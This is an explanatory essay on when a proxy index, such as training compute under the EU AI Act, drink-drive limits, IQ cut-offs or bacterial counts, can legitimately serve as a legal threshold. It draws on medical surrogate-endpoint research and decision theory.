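# Whether a proxy index correlated with a harmful outcome can serve as a legal threshold

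## What it means to use a proxy index as a legal threshold

In law, a proxy index is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the outcome the rule is about, as when age stands in for maturity or a breath-test reading for dangerous driving. Legislators like such quantities because officials can check them easily. Critics object that the quantity measured does not itself cause the harm. No single field has taken on the question of when this substitution is legitimate, but several have encountered it. Medical researchers have long worked with biomarkers that predict a disease without causing it, gerontologists disagree about whether years since birth are a good measure of ageing, and legal philosophers have written a good deal about rules that fit their purposes badly.

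The European Union's AI Act contains a recent example. Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots. It presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The figure was still in the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

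The operations used to train a model do no harm in themselves, and a model trained with 10^26 of them could sit unused on a disk indefinitely. The legislators were concerned with the risks that capable models pose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, that can spread at scale. The Act therefore uses the operation count as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes cumulative compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". But the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, while the compute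 threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it.

### What training compute is

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data, typically text, through the model and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes.

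The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, an integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base ten, 0.00031 would be 31 with the exponent −5. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one operation. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

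*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the NVIDIA A100, a chip that has since been superseded, as an example. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations per week. Reaching the EU's threshold would take roughly 53,000 A100s one week, or a single A100 about a thousand years, if they ran at full speed without pause.

Even a plain count of training compute needs a convention about what to include. The EU counts everything meant to improve the model before release: the main training run (pre-training), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, mainly because scaling laws, the measured regularities that connect compute with a model's error rate, describe pre-training. They add that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much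 compute as pre-training when they wrote, so leaving it out changes little. But they report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If both figures are right, a large gain in capability can come from work that adds little to the count under either convention.

Regulators accept training compute as an imperfect proxy because the alternatives are harder to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify the amount afterwards.

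### Index, target outcome and threshold

In the EU's rule, the operation count is the index. The target outcome is the harm, or the risk of harm, that the rule is meant to reduce. The legal threshold is the value of the index at which a legal consequence begins or ends, here 10^25 operations.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of how an index can fail to match its target. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is justified on the ground that only responsible drivers should drive. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases that lack the harm, because some of the fifteen-year-olds it bars would drive responsibly. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases that have the harm, because it lets some irresponsible forty-year-olds drive. Legislators know about both errors when they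 set the age at sixteen.

Schauer also argues that a generalization becomes a rule only when officials follow it even in cases where it gives the wrong result. He compares two instructions to a police officer. Under the first, she must cite everyone who drives faster than fifty-five miles per hour and nobody else, so she measures speeds and has no power to excuse a skilled driver on an empty road. Under the second, she must "ensure safe driving", so she has to judge each case, and fifty-five would be a rule of thumb at most. Schauer treats these as regions of a continuum, and a legislature can decide how firmly to hold officials to the number.

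Indices also differ in who sets their value. The regulated party does not choose the value of a natural index, such as date of birth, but does set the value of a designed input, such as training compute, when making the regulated thing. The AI Act's drafters counted on developers' control over compute. *Recital 112*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers allocate compute in advance and so know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

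### Four legal roles

The mildest kind of threshold only triggers closer attention. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, worked this way. A company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the US government, describe how it protected the model against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harmful things. The order did not forbid anything above the threshold. If a model above the threshold was harmless, the result was some unnecessary compliance work and a report.

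The EU's 10^25 threshold goes further by creating a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands until the affected party disproves it. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments fail, the model keeps its classification and the provider keeps the duties that go with it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so the Act can correct under-inclusion as well as over-inclusion. The power to add models is less usual than the power to exempt them. Schauer observes that an official who excuses a case from a rule seems to claim less authority than one who extends the rule to a case outside its words. The AI Act addresses this concern by granting the power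 to extend expressly.

A minimum driving age is a condition of permission to drive. A person below that age may not drive, and officials will not consider evidence of how well she would drive.

Finally, the threshold can be an element of an offence, something the prosecution must prove for a conviction. Section 5 of Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it a crime to drive with more alcohol in the breath, blood or urine than the prescribed limit. The Sentencing Council's *Drink driving* gives the limit in England and Wales as 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The prosecution does not have to show that the alcohol affected the driver. Someone who was only in charge of a parked car has a defence if he proves that he was not likely to drive while over the limit. Showing that he would have driven well is not enough. Parliament kept a separate offence, in section 4, for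 people who are "unfit to drive through drink or drugs". A legislature can therefore put both the index and the outcome it stands for in the same statute.

After choosing an index, lawmakers must still decide where to set the limit. Scotland measures alcohol in the same way as England and Wales but has a lower drink-drive limit. The Department for Transport's *Thousands of lives to be saved under bold new Road Safety Strategy* (2026) announced a consultation on lowering the limit for England and Wales, which had not changed since 1967.

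The same index can also serve different legal roles. The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability, and Florida used to require an IQ score of 70 or less from any prisoner who claimed that protection. If a prisoner scored above 70, the US Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014) explains, "all further exploration of intellectual disability is foreclosed". The Court struck the rule down because an IQ test has a margin of error, so a recorded 72 is compatible with a true score below 70. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), courts must now read the score as a range and allow a prisoner who scores 75 or below to present evidence about how he copes with everyday life. The test remains in use, but a low enough score has gone from being a condition of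 the exemption to something closer to a trigger for a fuller inquiry.

These cases recur in the debate, along with one from public health. Water authorities count certain bacteria that are mostly harmless but tend to enter the water with sewage.

| Index | Target outcome | Legal role |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in breath, blood or urine | Crashes caused by impaired drivers | Element of an offence |
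| Age | Irresponsible driving, in the case of the driving age | Condition of permission |
| IQ score | Execution of people with intellectual disability | Condition of exemption in Florida until 2014; since then closer to a trigger |
| Bacteria count in water | Illness in people who swim in it or drink it | Condition of permission to use the water |
| Training compute | Large-scale harm from highly capable AI models | Trigger in the revoked US order; rebuttable presumption in the EU |

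### What "is the proxy legitimate?" runs together

Someone who asks whether a proxy is legitimate may be asking any of five questions, and an index can do well on one but badly on another.

The most basic question is whether the index predicts the harm. If cases above the threshold are no worse on the whole than cases below it, the index is unsuitable. Whether changing the index would change the harm is a separate question. Blood alcohol predicts the harm and also affects it, since a driver with less alcohol in his blood drives better. The bacteria count may only predict illness, because a treatment that killed just the harmless species in the sample would lower the count and leave swimmers as ill as before. Training compute is harder to classify. It has some causal role, since the operations build the model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler expect a developer who cuts compute to end up with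 a less capable and less risky model, provided that the architecture and training method stay the same. If the developer finds a better method, less compute may not mean less risk.

If officials use a threshold only to decide which cases to examine, the index just has to predict the harm. If the threshold is meant to reduce harm by getting people to stay below it, lowering the index must also reduce the harm. Otherwise, people will comply and the harm will continue.

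Using a proxy index as a legal threshold also raises a question of fairness to the people the index gets wrong. A fifteen-year-old who would drive perfectly well has a complaint against a minimum driving age, and better statistics about fifteen-year-olds do not answer it. The age limit may still be justified, but on moral grounds such as the cost of testing everyone or the danger of letting officials make exceptions.

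An index may also predict well only until the law relies on it. A developer who would have used 1.1 × 10^25 operations can plan for 9 × 10^24 and put more effort into improvements after pre-training, whereas a fifteen-year-old cannot change their age to get around an age limit. The index can also become less reliable without anyone trying to avoid the rule. As training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so a fixed threshold no longer marks the same level of capability. Here, "drift" means such a change over time in the relation between a fixed value of the index and the outcome, as distinct from deliberate avoidance.

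The last of the five questions is how much legal consequence depends on the index, and it affects how good the other answers have to be. Heim and Koessler call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a cruder one for large-scale harm. They nevertheless recommend using it as an initial filter to identify which developers must notify a regulator and examine their models. They generally would not use it alone to determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. Part of the published disagreement about compute thresholds concerns this point. Heim and Koessler report that Hooker, in a 2024 critique, questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They grant that some of her challenges are relevant, but reply that she gives too little attention to the function a threshold can serve. Both sides could be largely right, because she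 doubts how well compute predicts risk and how long a threshold stays useful, while much of their defence concerns the size of the legal consequence. An error rate that would be intolerable in a criminal offence may be acceptable in a duty to notify a regulator.

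## Predicting a harm and causing it: the lesson of medical biomarkers

Medical researchers have had to take seriously the difference between predicting a harm and causing it. Testing whether a drug prolongs life can take years and thousands of patients. Testing only whether it lowers cholesterol or steadies the heartbeat is far quicker, and therefore tempting. Doctors who relied on this quicker evidence have sometimes given patients drugs that raised their risk of dying.

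### Where a correlation comes from

An index can correlate with a harm because it causes the harm, as blood alcohol causes crashes. Such an index can be used both to prevent the harm and to identify who is likely to cause it. A rule that leads drivers to drink less prevents some crashes, and police can also use the reading to find dangerous drivers and take them off the road.

The index and the harm may instead have a common cause. Sewage in a lake, for example, both raises the bacteria count and makes swimmers ill. Officials can use the count to decide when to close the beach. Removing only the counted bacteria, which are harmless, would not protect swimmers, but stopping the sewage would lower both the count and the risk.

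Sometimes the harm causes the index. Prostate cancer tends to raise the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, so doctors measure PSA to look for the disease. Lowering the PSA level would not in itself shrink a tumour, and it might hide one. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) raised a related concern about a trial of finasteride, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent prostate cancer. Finasteride changes PSA levels, which influence which men have a biopsy, so a lower number of detected cancers among men taking the drug could partly reflect a difference in how doctors looked for cancer.

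A correlation can also come from how the cases were selected. Suppose an inspectorate visits every large factory but visits a small one only after an accident. There are 500 factories of each size, and 50 of each have had an accident. The inspectors' files will cover 500 large factories, 50 of which had accidents, and 50 small factories, all of which did. Small factories will appear ten times as dangerous as large ones, although size makes no difference. Size would still help predict which of the inspected factories had accidents, but a legislature that based a size threshold on the files would be regulating all factories on a pattern that exists only among the inspected ones.

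A correlation between an index and a harm does not show whether the index causes the harm. The index will predict the harm either way, at least in the population that supplied the data. But changing the index alone reduces the harm only if the index is one of the harm's causes.

### Risk markers and surrogate endpoints

A risk marker predicts an outcome, whether or not changing the marker would change the outcome. Calling an index a surrogate endpoint is a stronger claim, because it means people trust the index to show whether an intervention improves the outcome.

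US drug regulators make this distinction in their terminology. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) is a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. Measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives are not biomarkers, because they measure the outcomes that matter in medicine.

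The glossary has seven categories. A susceptibility or risk biomarker indicates the potential to develop a disease in someone who does not yet have it, and a prognostic biomarker indicates how likely a patient is to have an event such as a recurrence. Both are risk markers in the sense used here. Diagnostic biomarkers detect a disease, monitoring biomarkers track it through repeated measurement, and safety biomarkers indicate toxicity. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than similar people to respond, well or badly, to a particular treatment or exposure, which is narrower than its name suggests. Response biomarkers show that the body has reacted to a treatment. Surrogate endpoints are a subclass of response biomarkers, so they fall outside the risk and prognostic categories.

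The FDA approves a biomarker only for a particular "context of use", which the proposer must state. The FDA's *Context of Use* describes this as the biomarker's category and its intended use in drug development. The agency's examples include a prognostic biomarker for selecting asthma trial patients who are likely to need hospital care during the trial, and a safety biomarker for detecting drug-induced kidney damage in male rats. Evidence that supports one use may be worthless for another. Law would also benefit from specifying how a score will be used, since an IQ score can either decide a case or only prompt further inquiry.

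In a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming said that correlation is enough to make a biomarker useful for detecting disease and assessing prognosis, but he argued that a surrogate endpoint must also lie on the causal path of the disease. His example was pregnant women with HIV. Those with a higher count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. But according to Fleming, raising the mother's count with the drug interleukin-2 has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus is transmitted. Doctors can still use the count to identify which mothers most need a treatment that works some other way.

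### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s, researchers often called a measurement a surrogate if it was closely enough related to the outcome and easier to observe. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If the treatment has no effect on one, it must have no effect on the other.

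Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, restated Prentice's requirements in simple symbols. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The expression f(T | Z) means the distribution of T among patients with a given treatment, and f(T) means its distribution among all patients. There are four conditions:

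- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true outcome.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke in a trial, two patients with the same blood pressure throughout the trial must have the same risk of stroke, even if one takes the drug and the other a placebo. For outcomes that occur over time, Prentice wrote the condition as λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)), where λ is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment.

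Because the conditions include the treatment, Z, an index can be a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice thought a universal surrogate impractical. He suggested that smoking histories might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, which would prevent cancer by getting people to smoke less. The same histories would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent lung cancer in people who go on smoking.

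Fleming and DeMets summarized the point in a phrase researchers still repeat, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They described four ways a surrogate can fail. One is that it lies outside the causal path of the disease, as the CD4 count does in Fleming's example. Another is that the disease harms patients by several paths while the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate, so the surrogate can overstate the benefit. A third is that the drug works by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming's 2011 talk gives the example of a trial of gamma-interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose weakened immune systems leave them open to serious infections. The researchers had planned to measure how much the drug increased the killing of bacteria, but they worried that this measure might mislead them and counted infections instead. The drug cut serious infections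 by 70% but had no effect on bacterial killing, so the researchers would have rejected an effective treatment if they had used the original measure.

The remaining possibility, which Fleming and DeMets considered the most important, is that the drug affects the patient in a way unrelated to the disease.

### A worked example

Suppose that heart patients with a regular heartbeat live longer than those with an irregular one, and that a new drug makes heartbeats regular. In a hypothetical trial, researchers give the drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000.

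| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat | 500 patients, 450 survive (90%) | 800 patients, 640 survive (80%) |
| Irregular heartbeat | 500 patients, 350 survive (70%) | 200 patients, 120 survive (60%) |
| All patients | 800 of 1,000 survive (80%) | 760 of 1,000 survive (76%) |

The drug improves the index, since 80% of patients on the drug have a regular heartbeat, compared with 50% of those on the placebo. The index also predicts survival equally well in both groups, with a survival rate 20 percentage points higher among patients with a regular heartbeat. Yet 40 more patients die on the drug than on the placebo.

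A regulator who saw only the heartbeat data would have expected the drug to save lives. Applying the placebo group's survival rates to the 800 patients with regular heartbeats and the 200 with irregular heartbeats in the drug group gives 720 + 140 = 860 survivors, a gain of 60. Prentice's fourth condition rules out this inference because the treatment still affects survival among patients with the same index value. Among those with a regular heartbeat, 90% survive on the placebo and 80% on the drug.

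We cannot tell from the table whether a regular heartbeat helps patients. It may help, with the drug saving 60 people by steadying their hearts but fatally poisoning 100. Or the heartbeat may only be a sign of underlying health. In that case the drug moves 300 patients from the irregular row to the regular row, and 210 of them survive, just as they would have without it. There would then be 660 survivors with a regular heartbeat and 140 with an irregular one. If the drug also fatally poisons 20 of these patients in each group, 640 and 120 survive, exactly as in the table. A less toxic drug with the same effect on the heartbeat would save lives in the first case but not in the second.

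### The CAST trial

Something very similar happened in the 1980s. People who have had a heart attack often have premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that such arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications, particularly sudden death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, effectively suppressed the extra beats. Although no trial had tested whether the drugs reduced deaths, the FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

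According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to see whether one would suppress the arrhythmia. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had worked in 1,727. In the main part of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had an index that the drugs were known to improve.

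After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 (432 encainide, 323 flecainide) | 743 |
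| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs had appeared to control. The investigators did not know why. Later results showed an increased risk of death with moricizine too.

CAST refuted the assumption that a drug which suppresses premature beats must save lives, but the original correlation still held. People with many premature beats after a heart attack were at higher risk, and a hospital could reasonably have used the count to decide whom to watch more closely. The trial also does not prove that the beats themselves are harmless. As in the invented table, a real benefit from suppressing them might have been smaller than some separate harm from the drugs.

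Fleming describes another such result, from a trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease, whose blood contains too few red cells. In both arms, each ten-point increase in hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug Epogen raised hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose did. On that basis, one would have expected at least a quarter fewer deaths at the high dose than at the standard dose, but there were 30% more.

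### Evidence from many trials

Prentice's fourth criterion is hard to verify because it requires a difference to be zero, and a trial that is too small can miss a real difference. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed instead estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect on the true outcome that the surrogate explains. They would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of this proportion exceeded some figure such as 0.5 or 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs objected that researchers can verify this only when the treatment has a "massively significant" effect on the true outcome, which is rare.

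They also constructed a case in which an index predicts the outcome, the treatment changes the index, and the fourth condition holds, but the treatment has no overall effect on the outcome. The index has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. Of 500 treated patients, the treatment moves 100 from the middle level to the better one and 100 from the middle level to the worse one. The gains and losses cancel, so 280 patients in each arm have the outcome. Prentice had foreseen this and added a condition to exclude exact cancellation. He thought the restriction would usually be innocuous but said that researchers must justify it from what they know about how the surrogate affects risk.

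A deeper objection is that unmeasured causes can distort the test of the fourth condition, in which researchers compare treated and untreated patients who have the same value of the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that this comparison is not equivalent to setting the surrogate by experiment. In the heartbeat example, patients whose hearts are regular only because of the drug may be frailer than patients whose hearts were regular without it. Comparing the two groups would then mix the drug's effect with the effect of frailty.

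The later approach uses many trials to address a more practical question, whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes individual-level evidence, that patients with a better surrogate have a better outcome, from trial-level evidence, that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Trial-level evidence requires a collection of randomized trials, each of which provides one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the outcome. Researchers usually summarize how well the first predicts the second with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

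Breast cancer shows how much the two levels can differ. When patients have drug treatment before surgery, the pathologist sometimes finds no remaining invasive tumour, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a complete response suffered recurrence, death and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But R² at the trial level was only 0.03, so how much a treatment raised the response rate barely predicted whether it prevented recurrences. Critics pointed out that there were few trials and that these compared very different treatments, so 0.03 may understate the true relationship. Buyse and colleagues reply that the individual-level correlation still cannot substitute for trial-level evidence.

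A surrogate performed much better in women who received drugs after surgery against HER2, a protein that drives some breast cancers. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, the effect on disease-free survival (how long patients live without a recurrence) predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. Using disease-free survival instead might halve the time to a trial's result. Recurrence comes late in the disease, close to death from cancer. Fleming, discussing colon cancer, where recurrence was also a good surrogate for survival, observed that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." An index closer to the harm is more reliable but becomes available later.

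A relationship established at the trial level can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 in ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link such declines to the growing number of treatments available to patients after the surrogate has been observed. A surrogate can also fail when a new drug works through a different mechanism. Statins had lowered LDL cholesterol and saved lives, so researchers had high hopes for torcetrapib, which lowered LDL and raised the "good" HDL cholesterol when added to a statin. They ended the trial early because more patients died on the combination than on a statin alone.

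Buyse and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise even with a perfect surrogate. Doctors may treat a patient more aggressively if she does badly on the index. If the extra treatment works, patients in the arm with the worse index live as long as the rest, and the index looks uninformative. The same could happen with a legal threshold. If officials inspect every case above the line and fix what they find, those cases may eventually do no more harm than cases below it. Someone who looked only at the harm figures might conclude that the threshold was useless and propose abolishing it.

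### Clean tests in Milwaukee

Water authorities test for coliforms, a group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. *E. coli* lives in the intestines of people and other warm-blooded animals, so finding it in water is good evidence that faeces have entered the water. Testing for one common group of bacteria is also far easier than testing for every virus and parasite that faeces might contain.

The correlation holds only if nothing between the sewage and the sample affects coliforms and pathogens differently. Chlorine does, because it easily kills coliforms and many dangerous bacteria, while *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite with a tough outer shell, survives ordinary chlorination. In the spring of 1993 the parasite got through one of Milwaukee's treatment plants, and investigators estimated that about 403,000 people fell ill. The treated water had tested negative for coliforms and met the quality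 standards then in force. It had become noticeably cloudier, which suggested that the filters were letting particles through, but this too was within the limits.

Chlorination was still worth doing, since it kills other organisms that would have made people ill. But a clean coliform test means something different after chlorination than before it. In an untreated lake, a low count suggests that little sewage has entered the water, while in treated water it may show only that the chlorine killed the coliforms. In the FDA's terms, these are two contexts of use, and evidence that the index works in untreated water does not show that it works in treated water.

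### Relying on an index provisionally

US law allows the FDA to act on a surrogate before anyone has validated it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes three levels of support. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but lacks the clinical data to count as validated. A validated surrogate has strong clinical evidence that a treatment's effect on it predicts a specific benefit, and it can support ordinary approval without further studies of that benefit.

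Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, if the drug treats a serious, life-threatening disease and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA has required later trials to confirm the benefit. It accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer as one such surrogate, despite the R² of 0.03. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous from the standpoint of surrogacy but clinically defensible. The FDA still requires evidence about long-term outcomes before it grants full approval.

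The procedure also covers intermediate clinical endpoints, which are outcomes that matter to patients but appear earlier than the final benefit. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for women who had already had a premature baby, on this basis. Fewer of the treated women had given birth before 37 weeks, and the hope was that this would mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found neither fewer births before 35 weeks nor fewer serious complications in newborns. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

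The Makena case shows the drawbacks of a provisional rule when confirmation is slow. It is weaker evidence about misleading indexes, although it is sometimes described as an example of one. The drugs in CAST improved the index, but Makena did not delay births in its confirmatory trial, so that trial could not test whether delaying them would have helped. Congress amended the law in December 2022 to address delays in confirmation. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their trials about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when trials fail to confirm its benefit.

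### Does a threshold have to be a cause?

These cases let us assess a simple argument against using an index that does not cause the harm. The argument is that the law attaches consequences to an index to reduce a harm, but changing an index that does not cause the harm will not affect the harm, so the law should not attach consequences to it.

A rule can reduce a harm without changing the index, so it can work even when the index does not cause the harm and changing it alone would achieve nothing. When officials close a beach because of a high bacteria count, the closure keeps swimmers away from the pathogens, and officials use the count only to decide when to act. Monitoring heart patients who have frequent premature beats can be useful even if the beats do not cause death. Any benefit from the revoked US order on AI would have come from the reporting and testing, so the order could have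 worked even if using less compute does not make a model safer.

Someone who defends a threshold in this way must instead specify the other intervention and show that it helps the cases the index selects. Selecting heart patients accurately for closer monitoring is no use if the monitoring does not save them. An intervention also does not always help the highest-risk cases most, so the FDA-NIH glossary separates prognostic biomarkers, which identify patients likely to do badly, from predictive ones, which identify patients likely to respond to a treatment. A legislator who knows only that an index identifies dangerous cases has the equivalent of a prognostic biomarker.

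The defence fails when people comply with the law by changing the index itself. Suppose the law fines a water company whenever the coliform count at the tap exceeds a limit. The company can avoid the fine by repairing a leaking sewer, which removes both the bacteria and the parasites, or by adding chlorine, which kills the bacteria but leaves *Cryptosporidium* behind. Such a rule uses the count as a surrogate endpoint, on the assumption that anything the company does to lower the count will also protect the public. Evidence that high counts predict illness does not support that assumption, just as the risk associated with premature heartbeats did not justify using encainide to suppress them.

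Few legal thresholds are purely of one kind. A rule requiring inspection above some value is meant to select cases, but it also gives people a reason to stay below that value, and some will find a way to do so without reducing the danger. How serious this is depends on which ways of lowering the value are available. Prentice's remark about smoking histories applies here, since an index can be a poor surrogate for one set of changes and a good one for another. If repairing sewers were the only way to reduce the coliform count, a limit on the count would protect the public even though coliforms are mostly harmless. Lawmakers can sometimes narrow the options, for instance by requiring companies to sample the water before disinfecting it.

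A legal threshold can fail even when its index is a cause of the harm. Cholesterol contributes to heart disease, and an analysis of 50 trials that Fleming and DeMets describe found that lowering it by an average of 10% reduced deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But the diets and drugs used to lower it increased deaths from other causes by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. A law that rewarded doctors for getting cholesterol below a set value would have counted both the earlier treatments and simvastatin as successes.

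## How accurate the index must be and where to draw the line

An index that officials use only to select cases must predict the harm, but no index predicts it perfectly. How much error is acceptable depends on how common the harm is and on the legal consequences of being selected.

### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

Statisticians measure under-inclusion and over-inclusion separately. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the index flags, so an index with low sensitivity is badly under-inclusive. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the index leaves unflagged, and low specificity means heavy over-inclusion. Someone deciding what to do about a flagged case needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

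Suppose that 20 of 1,000 chemical plants have a dangerous fault, and that an index of faults has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged plants are faulty, a predictive value of about 16%. This is far below 90% because there are so many sound plants that a tenth of them far outnumber the faulty ones. The index is still informative, because a plant chosen at random has a 2% chance of being faulty, compared with 16% for a flagged plant and about 0.2% for an unflagged one.

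With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity t, the predictive value is sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b)). If only 2 plants in 1,000 were faulty, the same index would flag about 100 sound plants for every 2 faulty ones, and its predictive value would fall below 2%. An index that works well where a harm is common can therefore be nearly useless where the harm is rare, even if its sensitivity and specificity don't change.

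Raising the threshold usually improves the predictive value but misses more of the harm. A higher threshold might flag 10 of the 20 faulty plants and 10 of the sound ones, so half the flagged plants would be faulty and half the faulty plants would be missed. A legislator cannot decide which of these thresholds is better from statistics alone, without some view of how bad each kind of error is.

### When a case is worth burdening

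Decision theory gives a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. Let C be the cost of burdening a harmless case, and let L be the loss that the burden averts in a harmful one, after subtracting what the burden costs there. Burdening the case averts an expected loss of pL, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

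The cut-off depends only on the ratio of C, the harm done by a mistake, to L, the loss averted. Officials should act on a probability above 10% if L is nine times C, and above 50% if the two are equal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, this sets C at ten times L, which gives a cut-off of 10/11, or about 91%.

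The same index can therefore justify one duty and not another. For example, it might be accurate enough to justify requiring the flagged plants to file a safety report, but not to justify closing them.

| | Safety report | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each sound plant (C) | £1,000 | £50,000 |
| Loss averted at each faulty plant (L) | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| Cut-off, C / (C + L) | 9% | 33% |
| Loss averted at 18 faulty plants | £180,000 | £1,800,000 |
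| Cost to 98 sound plants | £98,000 | £4,900,000 |

Closure averts ten times as much loss as the report at each faulty plant, but it costs fifty times as much at each sound one. A predictive value of 16% is high enough to justify the report but far too low to justify closure.

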